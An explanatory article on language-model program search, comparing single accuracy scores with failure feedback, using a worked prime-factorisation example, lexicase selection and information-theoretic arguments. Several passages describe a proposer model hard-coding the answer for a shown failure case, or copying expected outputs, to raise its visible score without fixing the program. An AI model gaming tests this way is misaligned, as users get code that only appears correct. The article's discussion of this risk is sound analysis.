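# Scalar accuracy rewards and structured failure feedback in program search by language models

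## How a language model searches for programs

Program search means repeatedly writing, running and scoring candidate programs to find one that meets a goal. Large language models now write the candidates. The model writes a program, a computer runs and scores it, and the model then writes another, with some record of earlier attempts in its prompt (the text it works from). Researchers have used this method to find new mathematical objects and to improve heavily used software.

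Many of these searches use a single score for each candidate program to guide the search. For tasks with right answers, the score is usually accuracy, the share of test examples the candidate gets right. Some designers hold that accuracy alone guides the search poorly, because two programs with the same accuracy can be wrong in different ways, so they add the failed cases to the model's prompt.

### One round of the loop

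The search has two main components, a proposer and an evaluator. The proposer is the language model, which writes the next candidate program based on the contents of its prompt. The evaluator is ordinary code that runs each candidate and reports how well it performed. A database stores the candidates and their results. The user supplies the evaluator and a first program, which can be as simple as a function that always returns the same value.

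*Agentic Reverse Engineering* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to follow by hand. The proposer has to infer prime factorisation from eight input-output pairs, with no description of the task. The input 1 maps to an empty list, 2 to [2], 3 to [3], 4 to [2, 2], 6 to [2, 3], 8 to [2, 2, 2], 12 to [2, 2, 3] and 30 to [2, 3, 5].

Each round begins with the system picking a parent, a stored program to build on, usually at random but with a preference for high scores. Suppose the parent returns its input inside a list, which is right for 2 and 3 and wrong for everything else. The system then assembles a prompt from the task instructions, the parent's code, often a few other programs from the database as inspiration, and some report of how they all did.

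The proposer returns a child program, which in many systems is written as an edit that gives a block of code to find in the parent and a block to replace it. The rest of the parent stays unchanged. In this example, the child might check whether the input is even and, if so, put a 2 in the list and halve the input. It then adds whatever remains to the list. The evaluator runs the child on the eight inputs, in a sandbox that keeps faulty code from doing damage, and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Five are right, but the child returns [2, 4] for 8 and also gets 12 and 30 wrong. The system stores the child with its score and starts the next round, perhaps with this child as the parent. In a later round, the proposer may replace the single check with a loop that keeps dividing by each possible factor, which makes all eight outputs correct.

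The vocabulary comes from evolutionary computation, an older family of methods that improve solutions through variation and selection. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (Lin, Nian and Fang, 2026) divides the round into selection, context, mutation, evaluation and update, where "mutation" is the proposer's edit. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same cycle as common to all existing systems. The cycle repeats without human intervention until it reaches a target score or exhausts its budget. Many systems also split the database into "islands", separate populations that exchange programs only occasionally, so that one early success does not crowd out every other approach.

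### Accuracy, visible examples and held-out tests

Write p for a candidate program and (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) for the n input-output pairs. The accuracy of p is

f(p) = (1/n) Σ 1[p(xᵢ) = yᵢ],

where the sum runs over all n pairs and the term 1[…] equals 1 if the program's output matches the expected output and 0 if it does not. In the factorisation example the parent has f = 2/8 = 0.25 and the child has f = 5/8 = 0.625. A score of this kind, one number per candidate, is a scalar accuracy reward.

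The visible examples are the pairs that the search uses for scoring or shows to the proposer. A program can score perfectly on them and still fail on other inputs. For example, a program made of eight if-statements, one for each pair, has f = 1 but gives no answer for the input 9. Researchers therefore keep a second set of examples, the held-out tests, out of the search and use them only to judge the final program. Dong and colleagues give each task eight visible examples and fifteen held-out tests. As far as the task allows, they remove from the tests any input that also appears in the visible examples. For all but their image-based tasks, they count a task as solved only when the final program passes all fifteen tests.

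When a program scores an accuracy of 0.625 on eight examples, an evaluator can feed back the three inputs it got wrong, along with the correct answers. In many mathematical problems, the evaluator instead measures the size or quality of the object the program constructs, and nobody knows the highest possible value. A valid but fairly small object gives the evaluator no list of wrong answers to feed back, so for these problems it could at most report crashes and broken rules.

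### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Programmers used genetic programming, which evolves programs by random variation, long before language models could write code. Someone has to specify by hand which changes the computer may try, and good sets of changes are hard to design. A language model trained on large amounts of human code can propose plausible changes without such a list.

FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, made the combination well known. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) paired a fast code-writing model with an evaluator and drew on the order of a million samples from the model. The user wrote a skeleton program, and the model rewrote only its critical function. The cap set problem is to find the largest collection of points in a certain grid with no three on a line. In eight dimensions, only four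 of 140 runs found a set of 512 points, which was larger than any then known.

FunSearch's prompt contained little besides two stored programs and the empty header of a third for the model to complete. The lower-scoring program was labelled version 0, the other version 1, and the header version 2. The order of the two programs was the only information the prompt gave about their evaluation. Programs that crashed, ran too long or gave invalid output never entered the database, so they could not appear in a prompt. Romera-Paredes and colleagues thought that the model made little use of context about the problem, and they regarded it as a source of varied programs with the occasional interesting idea. On that view, the search progresses mainly by selecting the better programs.

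AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the successor to FunSearch from the same laboratory, used stronger models, let them edit whole files of up to hundreds of lines, and needed thousands of samples where FunSearch had needed millions. One search produced a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs. Another produced a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources. AlphaEvolve's prompts were also fuller, and could include background material, scores and the result of executing a program. But the paper's abbreviated example prompt, for an image classifier, reports the current program's performance as three numbers above its code: an accuracy of 0.862, a loss figure and an average of the two.

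Novikov and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Performance fell both when every prompt started from the same initial program and when they left out the problem-specific context. They did not run a version that differed only in what the prompt reported about failures, so their experiment does not measure the value of that information.

Open-source versions and refinements followed, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. Lin and colleagues observe that most of this later work improves how the search is controlled, such as which parent to pick and when to abandon a direction. Much less work has examined what feedback to give the proposer after an evaluation, and the proposer usually still receives a program and its score.

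### Selection and the prompt

An evaluation result can influence the next round through selection, in which the system uses scores to decide which candidates to keep and build upon, and through the prompt. In most of these systems the proposer is frozen, meaning its weights do not change during the search, so it receives information from earlier rounds only through the prompt. The word "reward" can mislead here, since in reinforcement learning a reward changes the model itself.

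Selection needs an ordering, and a single number supplies one cheaply. FunSearch, for instance, puts programs into groups and picks group i with probability

Pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T),

where sᵢ is the group's overall score and T is a setting that controls how strongly the choice leans towards the top. With T = 0.1, the rule picks a group scoring 0.75 about twelve times as often as a group scoring 0.5. A bare list of failed inputs could not do this job until somebody had decided how much each failure should count against the others.

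The proposer, by contrast, must change particular lines of code. A score of 0.625 could come from mishandling odd numbers, large numbers, or repeated factors. A failure case records an input on which a candidate went wrong, along with the expected result and the actual output or error. For example, a record that the input 8 should give [2, 2, 2] but gave [2, 4] points fairly directly to the missing repetition. A score may therefore work well for selection but poorly in the prompt, and a designer can use different information for each.

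Existing systems already use scalar rewards and structured feedback differently. *RankEvolve* (2026) describes a search for better document-retrieval algorithms that uses one weighted score for selection but puts separate quality and speed measurements for each document collection in the prompt. DIO-Agent, which Dong and colleagues built to recover programs from input-output pairs, goes further by including individual failures in the prompt.

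| System | What selection uses | What the prompt carries from evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch (Romera-Paredes and colleagues) | Overall score, with programs grouped by their scores on each input | The order of two programs |
| AlphaEvolve (Novikov and colleagues) | One or more scores | Scores and, usually, the result of running the program |
| RankEvolve (*RankEvolve*) | One weighted score | Quality and speed for each document collection |
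| DIO-Agent (Dong and colleagues) | Accuracy, less penalties for complexity and memorisation | Accuracies and a few failure cases |

FunSearch is an exception among these systems. Its evaluator scored each program on every input, and the system used those scores to keep a variety of programs, but it did not show these scores to the language model that proposed new ones. Detailed results can therefore help with selecting programs as well as proposing them.

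Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, varied the two routes independently in 1,750 runs on nine families of tasks. Most of the tasks involved writing instructions for another model, and the rest involved writing Python functions. Each proposal edited the best candidate so far in half of the design and started again from the original seed in the other half. In both halves, they also varied the feedback in the prompt. Building on the best candidate made the largest difference, raising held-out accuracy by an average of 0.238 over the seven main tasks. The gain was this large partly because most of the tasks contain several hidden rules that a search can find one at a time, which Yang and Shi acknowledge favours methods that accumulate improvements.

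Their runs also show that the routes interact. The prompt lists the parent's failures, so a better parent changes the list. In one condition, the prompt listed only the first four failures. When searches kept returning to the seed, the proposer saw the same four every round, which made up 17 to 25% of the visible examples on the five tasks where feedback mattered most. When searches built on the best candidate, the proposer saw 46 to 86% in total, because solved cases dropped off the list and others took their place. Changing the rule for choosing parents therefore also changes the contents of the prompt, so a fair test of feedback has to keep that rule fixed.

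### The claim and its premises

Dong and colleagues argue for failure feedback on the grounds that many candidates can have "similar accuracy scores while failing for very different reasons". DIO-Agent therefore passes execution results back into later prompts. This is called structured failure feedback, which means recording an evaluator's failure cases or diagnoses in a fixed form and placing them in the proposer's prompt. The argument is plausible, but it depends on three premises, any of which could fail independently of the others.

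1. Equal scores hide different faults.
2. The proposer can use the hidden information.
3. Using it yields better programs.

Programs with equal scores can fail different examples. A researcher can check this premise without a language model by recording which examples each candidate passes and comparing candidates with the same total. The premise would not hold for a task where every nearly correct program fails the same hard example. In that case, the score would already identify the fault, at least for someone who knew the task.

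How much failure cases help the proposer depends on the model and on what else is in the prompt. A weak model may misdiagnose them, while a strong one may not need them because the prompt already contains the parent's code and, in DIO-Agent, the visible examples. With both, a strong model could in principle trace the code on each example and find the failures itself, so the feedback would save it some error-prone work but add no new information. To measure the benefit, an experimenter would have to give the same proposer the same parents with and without the failure cases.

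The premise about better programs is the hardest to settle, partly because "better" has two meanings. Failure feedback might help the search reach a high visible score in fewer rounds, or it might make the final program more likely to do what the user wanted. The first can happen without the second. For example, if a proposer is told that its program returned [2, 4] for the input 8, it could add a line that returns [2, 2, 2] whenever the input is 8. That edit raises visible accuracy from 5/8 to 6/8, but the program still gives the wrong factors for 16. Only tests outside the search could show that the edit didn't fix factorisation in general.

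## Why programs with equal accuracy can fail for different reasons

The first premise is that programs with equal scores can have different faults. This is easy to check by hand on the factorisation task, using three programs that each get five of the eight visible examples right.

Program A, the child program from the earlier example, divides an even input by 2 only once and then appends whatever is left, unless that is 1. Dong and colleagues use it to illustrate a search that has found conditionals but not yet loops. Program B tries every possible divisor from 2 upwards. When one divides the number, B records it and then divides it out completely, so it lists each distinct prime factor once. Program C is a lookup table that holds the answers for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and returns an empty list for anything else. Wrong outputs are in bold.

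| Input | Correct output | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [] | [] | [] | [] |
| 2 | [2] | [2] | [2] | [2] |
| 3 | [3] | [3] | [3] | [3] |
| 4 | [2, 2] | [2, 2] | **[2]** | [2, 2] |
| 6 | [2, 3] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] |
| 8 | [2, 2, 2] | **[2, 4]** | **[2]** | **[]** |
| 12 | [2, 2, 3] | **[2, 6]** | **[2, 3]** | **[]** |
| 30 | [2, 3, 5] | **[2, 15]** | [2, 3, 5] | **[]** |
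| Score | | 5/8 | 5/8 | 5/8 |

B fails on 4, 8 and 12, while A and C both fail on 8, 12 and 30. A pass/fail vector records whether a candidate passed each test. With 1 for a pass and the inputs in table order, B's vector is 11101001, and A and C share the vector 11111000. The vector therefore cannot distinguish A, a half-finished method, from C, a table of memorised answers. Telling them apart requires looking at their outputs. For the input 8, A returns [2, 4], which has the right first factor and a remainder that needs more dividing, while C returns an empty list.

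The programs also need different edits. In A, the single check for evenness has to become a loop that keeps dividing by 2. That corrects 8 and 12 and raises the score to 7/8, but 30 still gives [2, 15] because A only tries 2 as a divisor. So A's three failures come from two separate faults. In B, the line that records a factor has to move into the loop that divides it out, so that it runs at every division. This change brings B to 8/8 and makes it correct for every positive whole number. C has nothing worth keeping. Three more table entries would also bring it to 8/8, but they wouldn't help it factor any other numbers.

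### Counting what a score merges

With n tests, the number of pass/fail vectors that contain exactly k passes is

n! / (k! (n − k)!).

With eight tests, 56 of the 256 possible pass/fail vectors have exactly five passes, and all of them score 5/8. From zero passes to eight, the numbers of vectors are 1, 8, 28, 56, 70, 56, 28, 8 and 1. A score of 4/8 therefore merges the most vectors, while 0/8 and 8/8 each correspond to only one.

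The number of possible output patterns grows quickly with more tests. *Behavioral Program Synthesis*, by Krawiec, Swan and O'Reilly, gives the example of a 6-bit multiplexer, a circuit in which two input bits select which of the other four to output. It has 64 possible inputs, so candidate programs can produce 2⁶⁴ different output patterns, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The usual score is the number of correct outputs, from 0 to 64, and about a tenth of all patterns get the same score of 32.

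The multiplexer outputs a single bit, so anyone who knows that it failed a test also knows what it returned. In factorisation, a wrong answer can be any incorrect list, so A and C can have the same pass/fail vector and still behave very differently.

These are counts of possible vectors, and a real search produces far fewer. For example, hardly any program would factorise 30 and fail on 2. If every program that passed one test also passed all the easier ones, eight tests would allow only nine vectors, one for each score, and we could tell from the score exactly which tests a program had passed. In the factorisation examples, A and C come close to this order, but B passes 30 and fails on 4. How much information a score leaves out therefore depends on the task and on the candidates that the proposer tends to write.

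### Plateaus

A plateau is a set of programs that have the same score and are connected by small edits. Selection by score can't distinguish between programs on a plateau. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) describes a search loop that takes the top fifth of its programs as possible parents and picks among them with probability proportional to their scores. If A, B and C were all in that top fifth, they would be equally likely to become parents, even though B is one edit from a correct program and edits to C don't lead to one.

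A second difficulty is that a step in the right direction may not raise the score. Dong and colleagues' finished program differs from A in three ways. It has an outer loop that goes through all possible divisors, it has an inner loop that repeats each division, and it has no separate line for appending what is left. Someone could make these changes in several orders:

- Adding only the inner loop, for the divisor 2, raises the score from 5/8 to 7/8.
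- Adding the outer loop and removing the leftover line keeps the score at 5/8, because the program gains 30 and loses 4.
- Removing only the leftover line lowers the score to 2/8, because the program then gets only 1 and 2 right.

After the second of these edits, changing one word, "if" to "while", would make the program correct. A system that keeps a child only when it scores higher than its parent would discard this program, while one that accepts ties would keep it but not favor it over others with the same score.

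Plateaus probably do less harm when a language model writes the edits. Older methods changed programs at random and in small steps, so each intermediate program had to survive selection. A language model can make all three changes to A at once. Liang and colleagues draw a similar contrast between a model's deliberate edits and the random changes of classical evolutionary algorithms. Plateaus become a problem again when the full change is too large for the model to work out in one step.

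Extra terms in the score can break some ties. DIO-Agent subtracts 0.1 times a measure of complexity and 0.1 times a measure of memorisation from accuracy, which should put A ahead of C. This matters more because DIO-Agent sorts its visible examples from easy to hard, reveals them in stages, and starts each stage from the previous stage's best program. If a stage ended with the input 6, both A and C would have perfect accuracy, and there would be no failure case to show the proposer. Only the penalties could then prevent C from being the starting program for the next stage.

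### The evaluation bottleneck

Researchers in genetic programming encountered this problem well before language models wrote candidate programs. In *Behavioral Programming*, Krawiec and O'Reilly (2014) called it the "evaluation bottleneck" and hypothesized that richer feedback from evaluation can make a search more efficient. The present argument for failure feedback is close to theirs. The main difference is that in genetic programming the richer feedback went to the search algorithm, because random variation cannot read it.

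Krawiec, Swan and O'Reilly describe several consequences of the bottleneck. A pass on one test makes up for a failure on another, so different programs become indistinguishable to selection, and the population loses variety. Searches also tend to find programs that pass the easiest tests first, and can then get stuck. Krawiec and Liskowski, in *Automatic Derivation of Search Objectives*, add that the usual score treats all tests as equally difficult. In the factorisation example, returning an empty list for 1 adds as much to the score as factorising 30.

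The score also poorly reflects how many steps remain to a solution. In the factorisation example, the first repaired version of A scores 7/8, well above B. But it still needs a loop over all the other divisors, while B needs one line moved.

Krawiec and colleagues accept that a single number has practical advantages. It lets the same search algorithm work on any problem, and for some problems it is the only feedback available from the evaluator. But they argue that a good measure of a finished program is not necessarily good for guiding a search.

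Their own proposal goes beyond outputs by recording the intermediate values a program computes and training a simple classifier to predict the correct answer from them. If a small classifier can do this accurately, the program probably contains a useful part, even when its final output is wrong. *Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms* (2021) likewise treats examining individual test results as a first step and examining what happens inside the program as the next.

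### Lexicase selection

The best-known remedy is lexicase selection, which picks parents by their results on individual tests rather than by their total score. Spector proposed it in 2012, in *Assessment of Problem Modality by Differential Performance of Lexicase Selection*, for "modal" problems, in which a program has to do qualitatively different things in different circumstances. Spector's example was a geometry calculator that has to compute perimeters, areas, surface areas and volumes. A program that gets only the volumes right has a poor total score but contains something the final program needs.

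To pick one parent, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Put all the programs in a pool and shuffle the tests.
2. Take the first test and remove every program that does worse on it than the best program in the pool.
3. Go on to the next test, and stop when one program is left. If the tests run out first, choose at random among the programs that remain.

The algorithm shuffles the tests again for every parent, so each test is sometimes the most important one.

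With A, B and C in the pool, only two tests, 4 and 30, can separate them. If 4 comes up before 30, B drops out, and the choice between A and C is random. If 30 comes up first, only B survives. B therefore becomes the parent half the time, and A and C a quarter of the time each. Lexicase selection can separate B from the others but not A from C, because A and C pass and fail the same tests. Measuring how wrong each output was could separate them too, but that would require defining a distance between lists.

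The selection method matters more when scores are unequal. Suppose the pool holds only A2, which scores 7/8, and B, which scores 5/8. A rule that always takes the best scorer never picks B. FunSearch's rule, with T = 0.1, picks B about once in 13 times. Lexicase selection picks B whenever 30 comes up before 4, 8 and 12, which happens a quarter of the time. Programs like B, which have a lower total but do well on tests that others fail, are called specialists.

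In *Solving Uncompromising Problems with Lexicase Selection*, Helmuth, Spector and Matheson (2014) tested the method on problems where a program counts as a solution only if it does as well as possible on every test. They compared it with tournament selection, which draws a few programs at random and takes the one with the lowest total error, and with implicit fitness sharing, which still gives each program one number but divides the credit for each test among all the programs that pass it. The table gives the share of runs that found a solution, using the best setting of each rival method.

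| Problem | Tests | Lexicase | Tournament | Implicit fitness sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite algebra, first version | 27 | 99% | 7% | 73% |
| Finite algebra, second version | 27 | 100% | 26% | 88% |
| Circuit that multiplies 3-bit numbers | 64 | 100% | 0% | Not run |
| Factorial function | 10 | 51% | 1% | At most 1% |
| Word count | 242 | 5.5% | 0% | 0% |

Ties were unavoidable in the algebra problems because 1,000 programs could receive only 28 possible scores. The word-count result is small, at 11 of 200 runs, but those 11 programs also made no errors on 550 files that Helmuth and colleagues had kept out of the search.

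Implicit fitness sharing closed much of the gap on the algebra problems, so weighting all tests equally caused part of that gap. In the factorisation example, sharing the credit among A, B and C gives B about 2.33 points and the other two about 1.83, so B ranks first. But the reweighting barely helped on the factorial and word-count problems.

Lexicase selection takes more computing time than tournament selection. In the algebra runs, each generation took about twice as long. In the multiplier runs, which used a population of 5,000, each took about seven times as long as with the slowest tournament. Helmuth and colleagues also found that lexicase selection kept populations more varied, which they suggested may partly explain its success. On the word-count problem, at least 93% of the programs behaved differently from one another after the first ten generations.

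Later work has narrowed lexicase selection's advantage over tournament selection on one kind of problem, finding formulas that fit numerical data. In *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?*, Geiger, Briesch and colleagues (2025) scored each generation of programs on a new sample of only a tenth of the training cases. Tournament selection then performed about as well as a lexicase variant designed for continuous errors, and it ran much faster. Without sampling, it had done significantly worse on two of the three main synthetic problems. A plausible reason is that different programs score best on different samples, so specialists can be selected even under a single score. Exact ties are rare with continuous errors, though, so the result may not carry over to pass/fail tests like those for factorisation.

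### Selecting case by case with language models

By 2026 there were around 300 papers on lexicase selection, but few studied searches in which a language model writes the candidates. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Lexicase Selection*, Geiger, Schweim and colleagues (2026) call the method "underexplored" for such searches. They consider it promising because language models tend to produce similar outputs, which makes a search settle too early on mediocre candidates. But this tendency could also limit the benefit, because selecting by individual tests does little to distinguish programs that mostly fail the same ones.

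*GEPA* (2025) presents a system in which a language model improves another model's prompts, using a selection method closely related to lexicase selection. The paper reports that always building on the candidate with the best score often left the search stuck on one dominant strategy until its budget ran out. GEPA instead keeps as possible parents the candidates that achieve the best score on at least one example. As *AdaGEPA* (2026) explains, the system drops redundant candidates and then picks among the rest in proportion to the number of examples on which each is tied for best. For A2 and B those numbers are 7 and 5, so this rule would choose B five times in twelve, more often than lexicase selection does. At the end, GEPA uses the average score to decide which candidate to give the user.

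GEPA can change more than prompts. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) applied it to software agents, and in one case the winning version included changes to the agent's source code. According to the paper, selecting programs by their results on individual tasks can also preserve specialists that would be lost when selecting by overall score.

GEPA changes the prompt as well as the selection of parents. After selecting a parent, it runs it on a small batch of examples and gives the language model the outputs, the scores, a record of the execution and any feedback the task provides. Comparing GEPA with a search that uses only scores would therefore vary the selection and the prompt at the same time.

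Lexicase selection by itself changes only which program becomes the parent. It may pick B because B is the only program that factorises 30. If the prompt then contains only B's code and its score of 5/8, the proposer has no record that B fails on 4, 8 and 12, or that B lists the factor 2 only once each time.

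## How much a score tells the proposer

When a prompt gives a score instead of the full results, the information lost can be measured in bits. Picking out one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits, so a report with N possible values conveys at most log₂ N bits.

### Counting the bits

With eight tests, a score has nine possible values, from 0/8 to 8/8, and conveys at most log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits. A pass/fail vector has 256 possible values and conveys at most 8 bits. For n tests, the limits are log₂(n + 1) bits for the score and n bits for the vector, so the gap widens as n grows. With 100 tests, the limits are about 6.7 and 100 bits.

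Actual reports usually convey less, because some results are more likely than others. Suppose a program has an independent, even chance of passing each of the eight tests. The vector then conveys its full 8 bits, while the score conveys only about 2.5. A score of 5/8 leaves 56 equally likely vectors, and identifying the right one takes another 5.8 bits.

The outputs can carry far more information than the score. If a program could plausibly return any of 1,000 lists for each input, the eight outputs could convey about 80 bits. Most of those bits might not help find the fault, but some of them distinguish Program A from Program C.

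A failure case also includes the expected output. If the proposer has never seen the visible examples, an expected output such as [2, 2, 2] for the input 8 gives it some information about the function the user wants. The proposer could also copy that output into the program, which is one reason a designer might prefer a coarse score.

### Ideal and real proposers

The evaluator computes the score from the failure record. A proposer with the full record could therefore do the same calculation, ignore everything else, and act exactly as it would have with the score alone. Write F for the record, g(F) for the score and V for whatever the proposer tries to maximise. For an ideal proposer, one that makes the best possible use of its prompt,

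best expected V given F ≥ best expected V given g(F).

The two sides are equal when the extra detail never changes which edit is best. If V is accuracy on the visible examples, the inequality guarantees nothing about accuracy on the held-out tests.

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for an agent that receives feedback in words and never sees its reward. By the paper's measure of difficulty, learning from the feedback is no harder than learning from the reward if the feedback lets the agent tell apart any two hypotheses that imply different rewards. In the main example, the agent must find a hidden sequence of L reasoning steps, with S options for each step. The last column of the table gives the order of magnitude for S = 10 and L = 5, ignoring constant factors.

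| Feedback after each attempt | Difficulty grows as | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all the steps are correct | Sᴸ | 100,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | S × L | 50 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| All the correct steps | Constant | 1 |

The reward in this example is all or nothing, so it does worse than many scores would. If the reward were the number of correct steps, the agent could change one step at a time and keep each change that raised the count. That would take at most about S × L attempts, the same order as when the agent is told the position of the first wrong step. A scalar reward with partial credit could therefore close most of the gap between the first two rows.

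The proof also assumes that the agent can check whether a hypothesis fits the feedback. Xu and colleagues think researchers still need to test whether current language models have the abilities their method requires.

Real models can also do worse with more information. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, retry programming questions with different material in its prompt. Its accuracy was 42.5% when the prompt included the evaluator's output and, where available, a correct solution from another of its attempts. Adding the model's original attempt lowered accuracy to 39.3%. The share of new answers that produced the same evaluator output as the original rose from 10% to 30%, so the model seems to have stayed too close to its first attempt. Program search usually carries the same risk, because the prompt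 contains the parent program's code.

There is also evidence that models can use details about individual cases to repair invalid programs. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (2026) describes a search in which a model repeatedly revises programs for optimisation contests. When the model received a full report on each case, its next revision fixed 52% of the programs that had failed some cases, making them valid on every case. That share fell to 36% when the report gave only the number of valid cases and the total score, and to 41% when only the error messages were removed. The final scores also fell, by 13 to 42 points, but at the budget used these drops were too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

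### Amount and direction

A score measures only how good a program is. The proposer also needs information about which way to change the program, so the number of bits in a report does not determine how useful it is.

*The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers* (Nie, Kolobov and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between directional and non-directional feedback with a cup of coffee. A customer who complains that the coffee is too hot gives directional feedback, since the next cup should be cooler. A customer who says only that the temperature isn't right identifies what to change but not in which direction, and a mark out of ten identifies neither.

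Feedback on Program A can be more or less specific in a similar way:

| Report on Program A | What the proposer learns |
|---|---|
| It scored 5/8 | How good the program is |
| It failed on 8, 12 and 30 | Where the faults appear |
| For 8 it returned [2, 4] instead of [2, 2, 2] | How the output should change |
| The division by 2 has to repeat | How the code should change |

A failure case gives the information in the third row, and the proposer has to infer the fourth. This is easy when coffee is too hot, because the machine has a temperature setting to turn down. It is harder in a long program, where many different edits could correct the same output and some would correct only that output.

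Nie and colleagues tested directional feedback on a much simpler problem. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to minimise four standard mathematical functions of two variables, with ten attempts per run. In the basic condition, the model saw its earlier attempts and their values. In the other conditions, it also received either a hint about which variable to change or the derivative, which shows how the value changes with each variable. Both models searched better with the extra feedback.

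GPT-4 also made progress from the values alone, while GPT-3.5 often failed to find the minimum. This suggests that a list of scored attempts contains some directional information, because a model can compare two attempts and see which change helped. FunSearch's prompt provides the same kind of information by showing two programs in order of score. Nie and colleagues also had a model write advice based on the earlier attempts and their values. This advice worked better than the values alone but less well than the derivative.

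The models are old and the problems are very small. The derivative is also correct by construction, whereas a model's diagnosis of a failed program can be wrong.

### The analogy with gradients

The coffee example has a counterpart in numerical optimisation. Zeroth-order methods use only the value of a function at the points they try. First-order methods also use its gradient, the direction in which the function rises fastest. Lee, Boen and Finn (2025) argue in *Feedback Descent* that a score resembles a function value and written feedback resembles a gradient. Their system keeps the best text found so far, compares each new candidate with it, and adds the evaluator's explanation of the comparison to the next prompt.

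To show why direction might matter, they replace texts with points z in a continuous space of d dimensions and let r(z) be the quality of a point. The feedback supplies a direction v that on average equals α times the gradient of r, with random error of relative size σ. The system then takes a small step in the direction v. With a suitable step size, each step multiplies the expected distance from the best possible quality by at most

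1 − μα² / (L(α² + σ²)),

where L limits how sharply the gradient can change and μ ensures that the slope does not flatten out far from the optimum. If μ/L = 0.1 and α = σ = 1, the factor is 0.95, and about 14 steps halve the remaining distance. The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula.

For comparison, Lee and colleagues consider choosing N points at random in d dimensions and keeping the best. The expected shortfall in quality shrinks only in proportion to N^(−2/d), so halving it takes 2^(d/2) times as many points, which is twice as many in two dimensions and about a thousand times as many in twenty. They find that the number of points needed grows exponentially in a similar way when every point on a grid is tried.

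Random sampling and grid search are weak baselines, however, because neither uses earlier scores to decide where to look next. A method that receives only function values can estimate the gradient by changing each of the d variables slightly in turn, which takes about d extra evaluations per step. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012) note in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* that without noise, value-only methods can match gradient methods up to a factor that grows as a low power of d. So the exponential penalty applies to searches that ignore earlier scores, not to every search that relies on scores alone.

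Jamieson and colleagues prove that gradients have a lasting advantage when evaluations are noisy. After T evaluations, the error of a method that sees only function values shrinks no faster than 1/√T, even on well-behaved functions, compared with 1/T for methods that see noisy gradients. Cutting the error to a tenth would therefore take about a hundred times as many evaluations with values alone, and about ten times as many with gradients. Their own method achieves the 1/√T rate using only comparisons of which point is better. Tests of a deterministic program usually have no noise, so the advantage of gradients would matter more for programs with random behaviour or measured running times.

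In Feedback Descent's own theory, the number of queries also grows in proportion to the dimension d if each piece of feedback reveals only one coordinate of the gradient. A single failure case is probably closer to this situation than to a full gradient, since it concerns one input and often only one of several faults. For example, the failure on 8 points to Program A's missing repetition but does not show that the program never tries 3 as a divisor.

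The proof's largest assumption is that the feedback points in the right direction on average, which is what one would want to establish about a language model. The proof also requires a smooth surface, which programs lack because changing one word can break a program. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the theory as "motivation rather than rigorous guarantees" for text. Their case for text rests on experiments with drawings, prompts and molecules.

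*AGAR* (2026) gives an example of the analogy failing in program search. Its system followed TextGrad, a method that treats written criticism as a gradient, and let a model rewrite its own standing guidelines after reading critiques. Across 206 runs, the average text similarity between consecutive versions of the guidelines was only 0.18, so the rewrites were closer to fresh samples than to small steps. A harmful rewrite also stayed in place until the next one, because nothing checked whether the new version was better. Feedback Descent, by contrast, replaces its best text only when the evaluator prefers the new one.

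### The same argument in training

Researchers make a similar argument about reinforcement learning, where the reward changes the model's weights. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that a correct but redundant response and a compact one full of typos might both receive a reward of 0.8. A reward that only marks a response right or wrong can lose even more information. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that such a reward gives a single bit for each attempt.

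Two methods aim to let a model learn from critiques during training and then do well without them. In both, the model answers a question, a judge criticises the answer, and the model tries again with the critique in its prompt. The first method, self-distillation, uses the reward for the second answer to train the model to give good second answers from the original question alone. The second, feedback modelling, adds a training task in which the model predicts the judge's critique, which gives it practice at identifying mistakes.

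The learner was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the judge was a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The table gives the accuracy of the learner's first answer, with no critique available. The standard method, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

| Task | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, second attempt after critique | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
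|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500, after training on the DAPO problems | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |

The gains are large on the puzzles and small on mathematics. Putting critiques in the prompt during ordinary training improved the first answer on only one of these tasks, so the training method matters as well as the information. Self-distillation did worse when Song and colleagues replaced the critiques with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, which supports the value of the critiques' content. But the judge was about thirty times the size of the learner, so some of the benefit may have come from knowledge transferred from a stronger model.

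The experiment by Hübotter and colleagues avoids this problem and is closer to program search. The feedback came from running code, and the model served as its own teacher. With the feedback added to its input, the model recomputed the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in its original answer, and training moved its original probabilities towards the new ones. On recent contest problems from LiveCodeBench, accuracy reached 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO.

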